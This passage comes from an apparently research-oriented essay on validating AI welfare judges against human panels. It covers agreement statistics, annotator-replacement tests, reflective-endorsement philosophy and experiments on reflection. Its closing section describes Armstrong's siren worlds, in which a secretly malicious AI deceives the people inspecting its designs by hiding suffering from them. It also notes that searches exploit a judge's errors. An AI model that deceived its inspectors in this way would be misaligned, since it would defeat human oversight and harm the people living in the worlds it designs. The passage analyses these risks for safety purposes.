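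The three residents who agreed on every plan have an α of 1. If the judge that always answers "better" replaces one of them, the panel splits on five plans, so 10 of its 300 pairs of ratings disagree and D_o is 0.033. But nearly all the ratings are "better", so D_e is only 0.064, and α falls to 0.48.

### Swapping a person for the judge

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set aside one human rater at a time. For each item, they check whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters, counting a tie as a win for both. The judge beats the rater if its share of wins is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts are more expensive and people will more readily accept a slightly worse judge in their place. The judge passes if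 it beats at least half the raters after a correction for multiple tests. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

In these results, raw accuracy alone did not determine whether a model passed. In a task with 16 kinds of word association, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority only 39% of the time but passed because people agreed with each other only 33% of the time. In comparisons of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts, although that test was also harder to pass because it had fewer items.

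This procedure needs the same people to rate item after item, which is awkward if the council has several hundred residents with half an hour each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the requirement with a test that doesn't use the raters' identities. It works as follows:

1. Draw N scenarios at random from the N in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
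2. For each one, draw k human ratings, usually three.
3. Copy this panel, and in the copy replace one randomly chosen rating per scenario with the judge's.
4. Compute α for the human panel (α_h) and for the mixed panel (α_m).
5. Compute α_m − α_h + 0.1 × (1 − α_h). The last term is a margin, which with panels of three lets the judge increase disagreement by up to 10%.
6. Repeat all this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

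Suppose three residents rate each of 100 plans, half of all ratings are "better", and the residents are unanimous on 70 plans and split two to one on 30. Each split plan has two disagreeing pairs out of three, so D_o is 60/300 = 0.20. D_e is 0.50, which makes α_h 0.60 and the margin 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. Here is what one draw might give for three different judges, if the ratings stay evenly divided between "better" and "worse":

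| Plans that split after the swap | α_m | α_m − α_h | With the margin added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.63 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 31 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| 36 | 0.52 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The judge in the top row agrees with the residents more closely than a typical resident does, and the one in the bottom row will fail. The middle one could pass or fail. Its result is positive on this draw, but if results vary by a few hundredths between draws, more than 5% of them will be below zero. Rating more plans would reduce that variation.

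Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which told models to reason before answering, the models passed in 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95. The second figure is slightly inflated because it comes from trying up to five prompts on the same items and keeping the best. The council should choose its prompt using one set of scenarios and run the test on another.

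About 100 items were often enough for an accurate judge to pass. In simulations where the right answers were known, judges more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate ones passed under 5% of the time. On the real datasets, the models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 111.

The result depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed when inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed when rating the intensity of loneliness, which is probably the task closest to rating welfare. People's ratings of loneliness had an α of 0.90, and swapping in even the best model reduced this to 0.61. Models did better on moral verdicts about real-life anecdotes, where α among people was 0.38. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, although the weakest small model lowered it to 0.08.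 So a council can't assume that a model that passes on one kind of judgment will pass on another.

### When the panel stops agreeing

Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when α_h is at least about 0.2, because the margin grows as people disagree more. If the plans are so strange that residents answer at random, α_h is about 0 and the margin is 0.1. Replacing one resident with coin flips leaves α at about 0, so the result is about +0.1 and the coin flips pass the test. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when α_h was above 0.1, but began to pass at lower values.

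People are probably least sure of their judgments about optimized scenarios, and the council could easily miss this if it tested those scenarios together with ordinary plans. With 90 ordinary plans on which everyone agrees and 10 strange ones on which residents answer at random, α_h is 0.90 overall. The panel shares no signal on the strange plans, so the judge can give any answer there without lowering the agreement. The council should compute α separately for the strange plans. If it is near zero, passing on those plans is no evidence that the judge is right about them, and a bigger panel of the same kind won't help much.

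A low α can reflect firm disagreement as well as guessing. If half the residents are firm desire theorists, half are firm objective-list theorists, and the two camps disagree about every plan, α in a large panel would be about 0, even though it would be 1 within each camp. The council could tell this apart from guessing by asking the same residents again a month later. Time and argument may settle some of these disagreements, but probably not all.

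A majority vote handles lasting disagreement poorly because it gives a 55–45 split the same label as a 99–1 split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) preserves the split by asking a model about each dilemma as many times as there are human answers, then comparing the share of each group's answers that call the act acceptable. If 60% of residents accepted the altered town and the judge accepted it in 95 of 100 runs, the gap would be 35 percentage points. However, there is no particular reason to expect repeated answers from one model to vary as people's answers do. Asking the judge to predict the split may work better, since earlier work cited by Powdthavee found that models describe a population's answers more accurately than they simulate them.

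If the council knows which groups its residents belong to, it can also run the test within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with a dataset in which 123 people had rated the safety of every chatbot conversation. Four models passed against the whole panel. When the researchers divided the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model a few could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx people think. But it shows that a model can pass against a whole panel and still fail against part of it. In the researchers' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups passed easily even though it ignored the smaller one.

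The council cannot determine from statistics which camp should count. A cautious council could require the judge to be robust relative to each camp's ratings, which would protect each camp from plans it thinks the judge overrates.

### Who sits on the panel

Health economists have argued for decades about whose ratings of a life should count. A common method is to ask people how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in a described condition. If the answer is seven, the condition scores 0.7. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* used this method with both cancer survivors and the general public.

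Researchers often build a separate scale for each country to reflect national preferences. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* did this from 1,200 interviews across 12 states. Pain and discomfort mattered most to respondents, and the worst condition scored −0.733, meaning they considered it worse than being dead. Agreement with a panel from one country can't show whether an AI understands life in another. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, countries differed from the United States by −2.1 to +1.0 points of life satisfaction after accounting for income, health and other personal circumstances. In the four models' predictions, these differences were mostly within half a point of zero.

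Choosing a panel also means choosing between people who have lived with a condition and people who only imagine it. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review, found 82 articles with arguments for one side or the other. The choice affects the ratings. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions overall, but patients rated their own condition higher than the public rated it as a hypothetical one. This is probably partly because patients adapt. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* adds that healthy people tend to focus on what an illness takes away and largely ignore what it leaves unchanged.

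This is a good reason to put shift workers on a panel about the four-day week. Its implications are less clear for the altered town, where the engineers have made sure everyone is fully adapted. Those residents would presumably rate their own lives 97, so asking them wouldn't settle the dispute between desire theorists and objective-list theorists.

Experts are useful for what they know about a plan's effects. An economist may know that a four-day week at the same pay would close half the town's employers, which most residents would want to know before rating the plan. But this expertise doesn't make the economist a better judge of how much a free Friday is worth to a parent. Calderon and colleagues warn that testers could make an AI judge look good by comparing it with careless or unqualified raters, so they want testers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

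### How closely current models match people

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most favorable results. Models predicted the average ratings that 555 Americans had given to 555 combinations of a behavior and a place, such as crying on a bus, for appropriateness from 0 to 9. The sample was balanced by gender, age, politics and education, and each combination had about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

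The comparison somewhat favored the models, because they had to estimate the average while the participants gave their own views. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge which always gives the panel's average does at least as well as every individual rater on every item. A model can therefore do very well on such comparisons by accurately predicting average opinion.

The averages also hide some large errors. GPT-4.5 rated running at a football game 7.77, while people rated it 4.55. If a tester allowed overratings of up to one point, the model would fail the definition of robustness on this everyday example, even without a search for difficult ones. The errors were also correlated across models, so a second model would be only a limited check.

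The results are weaker for welfare itself. When the four models in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* predicted people's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, they were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers from the same survey. Still, the models' errors were largest for people who reported 4 or less, the group a council would presumably care most about getting right. These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) makes a similar, useful comparison for survey answers from 63 countries, scoring each model against a simple predictor that uses only the respondent's demographics. A model that can't beat this predictor would give the council little more than it could get from a table of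 demographic averages.

Models can also agree with people's ratings for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with samples of 125 and 742 people. Both the models and the people rated a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but described the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

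Machidon and colleagues found a similar difference. Claude and ChatGPT matched the human majority 92% of the time on questions about which option was better for overall welfare. The researchers compared the reasons for answers only on everyday moral questions. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the principles that two annotators cited overlapped by 0.42, and those that annotators and models cited overlapped by 0.35. This gap seems modest, since people often cited different principles from each other. The models overlapped much more with each other, at 0.69, so they may share a way of reasoning that people don't.

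Measured agreement also depends on how much the ratings are averaged. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of how chatbots behave. On single samples of text, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and they rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot. A council choosing one plan needs the figure for single plans, which will usually be lower.

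### Rating the scenarios that a search finds

If the panel agrees with the judge about ordinary plans, that is little evidence that it would agree about the altered town, so the panel has to rate optimized scenarios too. The council could finish building the judge, run its program with as much searching as it expects anyone to do, and give the highest-scoring descriptions to people who have seen neither the judge nor its ratings.

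Alpha works badly on such a set because the descriptions all look good. Suppose residents answer "better" 97% of the time, with the occasional "worse" scattered at random. Two residents then agree about 94% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so α is 0. Adding some ordinary and terrible plans would raise α, but only because people easily agree that famine is bad. The psychometric study includes a similar warning about its own figures, since its researchers chose samples with a wide range of scores. For optimized scenarios, it makes more sense to measure the overrating directly, as J(s) − R(s).

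Three residents are too few to show whether the judge has overrated a particular town. In the study by Strimling and colleagues, an average of about 40 ratings had a typical standard error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 9, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. If residents vary as much, relative to the scale, when they rate from 0 to 100, the average of three residents' ratings has a standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than the tolerance of 10. With 40 residents, the standard error is less than 4 points.

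Measuring each gap also avoids a weakness of AltRA-Test, which depends on average agreement. In the worked example, each additional plan that splits the panel lowers α by about 0.013, and the margin is 0.04. A judge that was otherwise exactly as good as a resident could approve two altered towns that every resident rejected and still get a result above zero.

Neither method can reveal a mistake that the panel and the judge share, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge about their test. Such mistakes are likely because models learn from what people write and how they rate things. If healthy people underestimate how good life with a disability can be, a judge that has learned from them will probably do so too, and it will agree closely with a panel of healthy people.

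A search makes this worse because it exploits all the judge's errors, including those it learned from people. The program might find a description of the altered town in which every resident has everything they want and nobody mentions the porridge. The panel might give this 95, only two points below the judge's rating, and the judge would pass. Testers can discover the shared mistake about disability by asking people who live with a disability. Nobody has lived in the altered town, so the council can't check its panel this way.

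## Endorsement after reflection

A panel may give the altered town 95 only because nobody mentioned the porridge. The obvious remedy is to tell residents everything relevant, let them think and argue about it, and ask them again. This suggests a stronger reference standard than a panel's immediate ratings. Under this standard, a verdict is correct if people would accept it after enough information, time and argument. Reflective endorsement is approval that a person gives under those conditions and then keeps.

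Most people already use something like this standard. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, a helpful friend should stop them, because they wouldn't want to drink it if they knew what it was. It is harder to say how much a person can learn and change before the resulting judgment is no longer an improved version of their own.

### Where the standard comes from

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his method as working back and forth between judgments about particular cases and the principles that we believe govern them. People start by dropping unreliable judgments. An Encyclopedia.com article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, lists those that don't last, those held with little confidence, and those formed in distress. People then look for principles that account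 for the remaining judgments, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, they may revise either one. A resident who thinks that getting what you want is all that matters, and also that the altered town is dreadful, has to revise one of those views. In the "wide" version of the method, people also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. Rawls didn't assume that anyone would ever reach a final equilibrium, or that only one exists.

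Roderick Firth offered a definition rather than a method like Rawls's. In 1952 he proposed that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to EPFL's reference page on the theory, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, is "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to imagine everything vividly), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Limiting the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular, since an observer who already knew what was right could not help define it.

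Richard Brandt and Peter Railton asked what is good for a particular person. In 1979, Brandt defined a rational desire as one that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, and held that people fare well when they get what their fully informed selves would desire. But fully informed people don't always want what would help their uninformed selves. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know them. Railton's 1986 definition avoids this problem by relying on what the informed person would advise his actual self to want. A person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid knowledge and without errors of reasoning.

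These definitions can lead to different judgments of the altered town. Firth's observer is an impartial outsider with normal human reactions, who might well be horrified by it. Railton's adviser is a better-informed version of each resident, so its advice depends on whether that version comes from before or after the alteration. A version from after it would probably want her to have her porridge, which would support a score near 97, while a version from the week before might advise her to leave.

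Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would work this out from a model of people's minds, so nobody would have to do the reflecting themselves. Yudkowsky expected some answers to be unpredictable or self-contradictory, and others to be at a great "distance" from present views. The distance is short if a person would readily agree with the answer once someone explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. He wanted the AI to require much more agreement and predictability before doing something for people than before preventing something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't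 grasp, that is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

### From endorsement to correctness

Suppose the council's residents reflect on the altered town for a weekend and settle on a rating of 15. The council needs four premises to conclude that 15 is correct and that the judge's 97 is far too high:

1. How good a situation is for the people in it is whatever the relevant people would judge it to be after adequate information, time and argument.
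2. The residents who took part are the relevant people, or judge as the relevant people would.
3. The information, time and argument they had were adequate.
4. They accept the rating now, and would still accept it after any further facts and arguments, in any order.

An experiment can provide evidence for the last two premises, although it can't try every possible argument. The first is a philosophical claim, and gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate, quotes a problem for it that David Enoch raised in 2005. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't make it wrong. Likewise, if there is an independent fact about how well the town's residents fare, it clearly makes sense to inform people before asking them about the town. If people's verdicts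 create that fact, we need another explanation of why informed verdicts create it and hasty ones don't.

James Griffin's view avoids this puzzle. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Griffin holds that a desire is reasonable only if its object is good, so the desire can't be what makes the object good.

The council doesn't have to settle this. It can replace the first premise with the weaker claim that reflection removes more mistakes about welfare than it adds. The conclusion then becomes that 15 is probably closer to the truth than the panel's first answer of 95. crazy88 and the co-author defend Yudkowsky's proposal in a similar way. They treat it as a way to find out what people value rather than a definition of value, so it has to be reasonably accurate but not right in every conceivable case. Reasonable accuracy is also enough for a test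 of an AI judge. But the claim about reflection is partly empirical and could be false, for instance if most of the arguments people hear are persuasive but bad.

### Whether anyone could appreciate both lives

David Sobel and Connie Rosati attacked the most demanding version of the standard, which treats only full information as adequate. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. A resident who has loved porridge for ten years, for example, can't try the old town without the influence of those years. Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is for the evaluator to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it. The evaluator would remember being content with porridge while also remembering close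 friends and a career, which might distort the comparison. Sobel adds that the process might drive the evaluator mad.

Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so different idealized versions of the same person may give conflicting advice. The altered resident and her earlier self are an extreme case. He worries that an evaluator used to perfection might see an ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage, and decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. A milder form of this could spoil the council's test. If residents spend a weekend imagining 300 years of good health, they may come back and rate the four-day week at 30. The judge's 72 would then look like a serious overrating even if it was about right.

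Norlin's (1995) review describes Rosati's objections, which concern the adviser's character. What is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, but her fully informed adviser may care about other things. For example, a tactless person's adviser needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends. If the tactless person has no empathy, she may not be moved by what the adviser wants for her. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. A sympathetic life and an obtuse one develop different sensibilities, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between peach and licorice ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be too changeable to have a character of its own from which to prefer either.

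Norlin replies that these objections apply only to full information, and may not apply if we ask for everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati has also shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. gwern makes a related reply to Sobel, who requires an evaluator that never errs. An agent following any moral system might err in some constructed case, so this requirement would count against every moral system.

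crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single evaluator with a parliament. Its members are versions of the person from different times and with different histories, and they vote and trade with one another. Nobody then needs amnesia, and the voting gives a way to combine conflicting advice. The proposal has its own difficulties. No member has lived every life, the outcome depends on who gets a seat, and the members might still look down on ordinary lives.

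For most plans, these replies seem good enough. Parents and shift workers can tell each other a lot about a four-day week, and small errors don't matter much. The altered town is harder, because residents could learn every fact about it and still not know what it is like to want nothing but porridge. How much this matters depends on the theory of welfare. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that only how you feel about a life when you are leading it counts, not how you would have felt about it otherwise. On that view, the council has asked the wrong people. An objective-list theorist would reply that the panel misses very little, since the losses count whether or not anybody minds them.

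### When to stop reflecting

It is hard to say what counts as adequate reflection without assuming part of the answer. Two residents who know all the facts about the altered town may still disagree about how much contentment matters compared with friendship. The council therefore has to choose how people will weigh such things, whether in calm private thought, in discussion or in a formal vote. These choices aren't neutral. For example, showing people a vivid film about the contented residents will probably lead them to give contentment more weight.

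Residents could choose the procedure themselves, but they might disagree about that too, or choose one that protects their present opinions from challenge. The council could instead use the procedure that people would choose after reflecting, but then it needs to know which kind of reflection to use. Requiring approval from people who have been through the procedure is no safeguard either. Residents altered by the engineers will probably approve of the alteration, and nearly any change of values would pass this test if it was thorough enough.

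Reflection also has no natural stopping point. Whatever limit the council sets, another week or another hundred people might have exposed a mistake. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants reflection to define the right answer, but the council only needs a procedure that is better than a panel's first impressions. It can extend that procedure in small steps, getting the residents' approval before each one.

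These choices would matter little if every reasonable procedure led to about the same rating. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that we can be somewhat confident that fully rational people's desires would converge. Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith hadn't adequately justified this. Experiments can't make anyone fully rational, but they can show whether modest reflection makes people's verdicts depend less on accidents such as the order of the questions.

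### What reflection does in experiments

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

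In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting it 3.2 on average if they read this dilemma first, and 4.2 if they had just read a version in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. That one-point difference is a sixth of the scale's range, equivalent to about 17 points on the council's scale and well above the tolerance of 10.

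The wording of a dilemma also had a large effect. Participants imagined a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

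Telling people to reflect didn't detectably reduce either effect, and their verdicts still depended on order. Philosophers who reported expertise or a stable opinion on these problems were no less susceptible. The instruction did change how people answered, doubling the median time on the first boxcar case from 49 to 98 seconds and reducing the share of participants who gave both boxcar cases the same rating from 54% to 39%.

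Still, 98 seconds alone with a dilemma is very little reflection. Nobody gave the participants new arguments or discussed the cases with them, and the questions were about what to do rather than how well people fare. The study is good evidence that the council can't get a stable verdict just by recruiting philosophers or telling people to think carefully, but much weaker evidence about whether a weekend of argument would produce one.

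General principles may be steadier than verdicts on cases. Among the philosophers, 59% or 62% agreed that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, depending on the order of the cases. But an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a 16-percentage-point difference between orders on the same principle, so the question is far from settled.

People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answers. In Hall, Johansson and Strandberg's *Lifting The Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 volunteers marked on a paper survey how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, some about general principles and others about issues in the news (reported by Corbyn in *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*). When they turned the page, the survey swapped two of the statements for their opposites but left the marks in place.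 The researchers then asked the volunteers to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just given.

A fluent defense of a rating is therefore poor evidence that the person holds it. If the council secretly changed a resident's rating of the altered town from 15 to 85, she might still argue well for the 85. She would presumably be more likely to notice the change after a weekend of debate than after a few minutes with a survey. The council could test this by changing a few ratings, asking residents to explain them, and telling them about the changes afterwards.

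Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, involve much more reflection. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree, and take the survey again. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Compared with a control group, they moved substantially closer together on many of the most polarizing proposals.

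This shows that information and discussion can change people's views a lot, but not that the new views are better. It also doesn't show whether other briefings would have led the same people to different views. To find out, the organizers would have to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, or the same ones in a different order.

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, used language models as mediators. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted statements the group might share, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to select a draft. Members criticized the draft, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were often less divided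 afterwards.

But people can agree on a statement without agreeing on a rating. Residents who rate the altered town 15 and those who rate it 90 might all accept that "the town gives people what they want, though many of us would not choose it". A system that searches for statements people will endorse can also exploit people's weaknesses, just as a search for high ratings exploits an AI judge's errors. Some statements will win because of skillful wording. The council would be safer using an AI to pass arguments between residents than using it to choose their conclusion.

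### Correcting a mistake or changing the person

If residents change their minds during a test, the council needs to know whether they have corrected a mistake or acquired different values. Suppose a resident lowers her rating of the altered town when she learns that engineers changed what people there want. That looks like a correction, because she had assumed that the people there wanted ordinary things, and she would probably have agreed beforehand that it mattered whether they did.

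Now suppose the council gives her a drug that makes her want only porridge, warmth and a background hum for a week. She enjoys the week, and afterwards she rates the town 90. Nobody has lied to her, and she knows something about the town that other residents don't. Perhaps she has discovered how good that kind of contentment is, or perhaps the drug has left her with a lasting taste for it. In either case, she will probably believe she has made a discovery.

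It helps to ask whether the same method could have persuaded someone of the opposite. A speaker who can persuade a room to rate a town 15 on Saturday and 90 on Sunday tells them little about the town. But this check isn't decisive. Many people love whatever music they happened to hear as teenagers, and that doesn't make their love of it a mistake. A hermit's memoir might also convert readers to solitude through its particular content, without saying anything false, and leave them unsure whether they had learned something or merely been charmed.

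The council could use Yudkowsky's idea of distance to check the residents' changes of mind. It could ask those who changed their minds to write their reasons on a page, then show the page to people who haven't been through the process. If most of the newcomers readily agree, the change was at a short distance and was probably a correction. If the reasons convince only those who spent the whole weekend on them, the case is less clear. The arguments may be good but slow to understand, or the process may have changed the participants, a risk that grows when a persuasive AI does much of the talking.

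### A reflection test for the council

The council could recruit a held-out panel of 400 residents and have them rate several scenarios before hearing any arguments. It would then give them the facts that supporters and critics of each scenario consider relevant. For the altered town, these would include how people came to want porridge and what they gave up.

People who sincerely hold each view should supply the arguments and have a chance to answer their opponents. A desire theorist will usually make a better case for the altered town than a council officer who finds it repulsive. An AI can help find facts or improve the writing, but the council shouldn't use the one it is testing, because that one may be most persuasive about the things it gets wrong.

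There is no correct amount of time for reflection, but the council can check whether it has allowed too little. Residents could rate the scenarios after each day of a weekend and again a month later. If the average rating is still changing, or if individual residents keep changing their ratings in opposite directions, the group hasn't reached a stable verdict.

A randomly chosen half of the residents hear the case for the altered town first, and the other half hear the case against it first. In a second round a few weeks later, each group hears the arguments in the other order. The residents already know the arguments by then, so this round mainly shows whether they keep their verdicts. Comparing the two groups after the first round better measures how much the order affected them.

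The council should also include some ordinary plans. If residents' rating of the four-day week drops from 75 to 30 after they discuss the 300-year town, the test may be measuring the contrast that worried Sobel. The council could also leave an important fact, such as unsafe drinking water, out of a description until residents have rated the plan. If they don't lower their ratings when they learn about the water, the council has little reason to think the process corrects mistakes.

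Different orders may produce different final ratings. Let R_min(s) and R_max(s) be the lowest and highest average ratings that the different routes produce for scenario s, and let e be the tolerance for overrating, as before. Then:

- if J(s) − R_min(s) ≤ e, the judge passes on every route;
- if J(s) − R_max(s) > e, the judge fails on every route;
- otherwise, the result depends on the route.

The table applies this to two judges, with a tolerance of 10.

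| Residents' average, case for the town first | Residents' average, case against first | Judge that gives 97 | Judge that gives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13 | Too high by 80 to 84, fails | Too high by 33 to 37, fails |
| 70 | 20 | Too high by 27 to 77, fails | Between 20 too low and 30 too high, unresolved |
| 92 | 88 | Too high by 5 to 9, passes | Too low by 38 to 42, passes on overrating |

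In the middle row, the order of the arguments makes a very large difference, but the judge's rating of 97 is too high in either order. So the council can sometimes reject a rating even if reflection doesn't lead to a single answer. With 200 residents in each group and a standard deviation of 20 among their ratings, the standard error of the difference between groups is 2 points, so chance could account for most of a 4-point gap but not most of a 50-point gap.

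Averages can also hide a split between residents with firm, opposing views. If half the residents in each group settle on 5 and the other half on 95, both groups will average 50 and show no order effect, so the council should repeat the calculation separately for residents on each side.

If order does matter, more rounds can help explain why. If the gap between the groups falls from 24 points to 12 and then to 6, the early difference probably came from too little reflection. If the gap stays at about 24, more of the same reflection probably won't remove it. The fourth premise is then false for this scenario, at least for the residents as a group, and reflection has not led to one correct rating for the judge to match.

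Even if the gap shrinks to zero, the final rating may still be wrong, because both groups heard the same advocates and may share the same blind spots. The council could give each group different advocates and briefing materials, which would at least expose errors that came from one set. If the groups still disagree, the council could apply Yudkowsky's asymmetry and rely on the lowest rating, so that a strong objection from any one group would stop a plan. This would protect the town from the porridge, but it might also rule out 300 years of good health if one group talked themselves into dreading it.

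## When people cannot judge an optimized world

A weekend of argument helps only if residents can judge a town once they know the facts and have thought about them. They may be unable to judge some optimized scenarios, however long they deliberate. The council would then have the judge's rating but no human verdict worth comparing it with. What the council can do depends on why people cannot judge the scenario.

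### Four ways the human verdict can fail

Residents may lack a decisive fact, as when a panel gives the altered town 95 because nobody mentioned the porridge. Supplying the missing fact fixes this completely. But any description of a whole town leaves out nearly everything, so nobody will ask about the engineers unless someone already suspects them.

A scenario can also be too big to take in. Suppose the program supplies life histories for the 300-year town, with one page for each year of 10,000 residents' lives. That is 3 million pages, which would take 27 years to read at 300 pages a day. Nobody could weigh all those facts, and adding more would make the problem worse. A summary would help, but the panel would then be rating the summary, and whoever wrote it would already have decided what matters.

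An accurate description can still mislead because of how it was selected. The program could write 100,000 accurate descriptions of the altered town and keep the one that readers like best, perhaps one that opens with a birthday party. Whether more information helps depends on who picks it. If the program does, residents will probably hear about more birthday parties, whereas an inspector who visits fifty households at random will soon learn about things the program left out, such as the porridge.

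Finally, people's values may not settle the case, as in the dispute over contentment and friendship in the altered town. Some residents may find they have no view. More information won't resolve this unless the disagreement rests on a factual mistake.

The council can partly tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time. It can add a fact it suspects was left out, divide a long history among several residents, or replace the description the program chose with a plain one. If the ratings then change a lot, the council has found at least part of the problem. If residents understand the plain description well and still disagree, the cause is probably a difference in values.

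### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a case in which hidden facts, size and selected appearance all make a world harder for people to judge. A superintelligent AI is secretly malicious, but its makers allow it only to design future worlds for people to inspect, each with an honest plan for creating it. If people approve a world, the plan goes ahead. The AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds, so it designs one that people find irresistible and that contains terrible suffering where they will never look. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

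Such a world might look strange at first but hint at something deeper. The longer people study it, the more they seem to learn about their own values, and they find a beautiful answer to every doubt. This is a problem for the council's reflection test, because residents' ratings could rise day after day whether they were learning something or falling for a siren world.

The malicious AI is there only to show that siren worlds are possible. Armstrong's argument that a search could find one without any such AI has five steps:

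1. A future world is vast, and people's means of inspecting it, including their values, their follow-up questions and their cleverest checks, are much simpler than the world itself.
2. Some possible worlds would therefore pass every inspection and still contain enormous suffering.
3. These worlds are possible whether or not anyone sets out to design them.
4. An unrestricted search through possible worlds will eventually reach them.
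5. If the search keeps the world that does best on inspection, it may return one of them.

The first step is hard to deny. The second fails only if people's criteria already cover everything that matters, in which case they have solved the problem of specifying a good outcome. The last step is less certain, because a siren world also has to rank above every good world. Armstrong acknowledges that making people happy may be easier than faking their happiness and hiding their misery, so good worlds may greatly outnumber siren worlds.

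His second category is marketing worlds, which appeal to inspectors as strongly as possible, by whatever means, and need not hide any suffering. People in a good town don't constantly try to show strangers that they are happy, so inspectors will rank it below a town that puts all its effort into impressing visitors, which may be a bad place to live. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because the search will then favor towns that both pass the checks and charm the inspectors.

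### How many worlds to search

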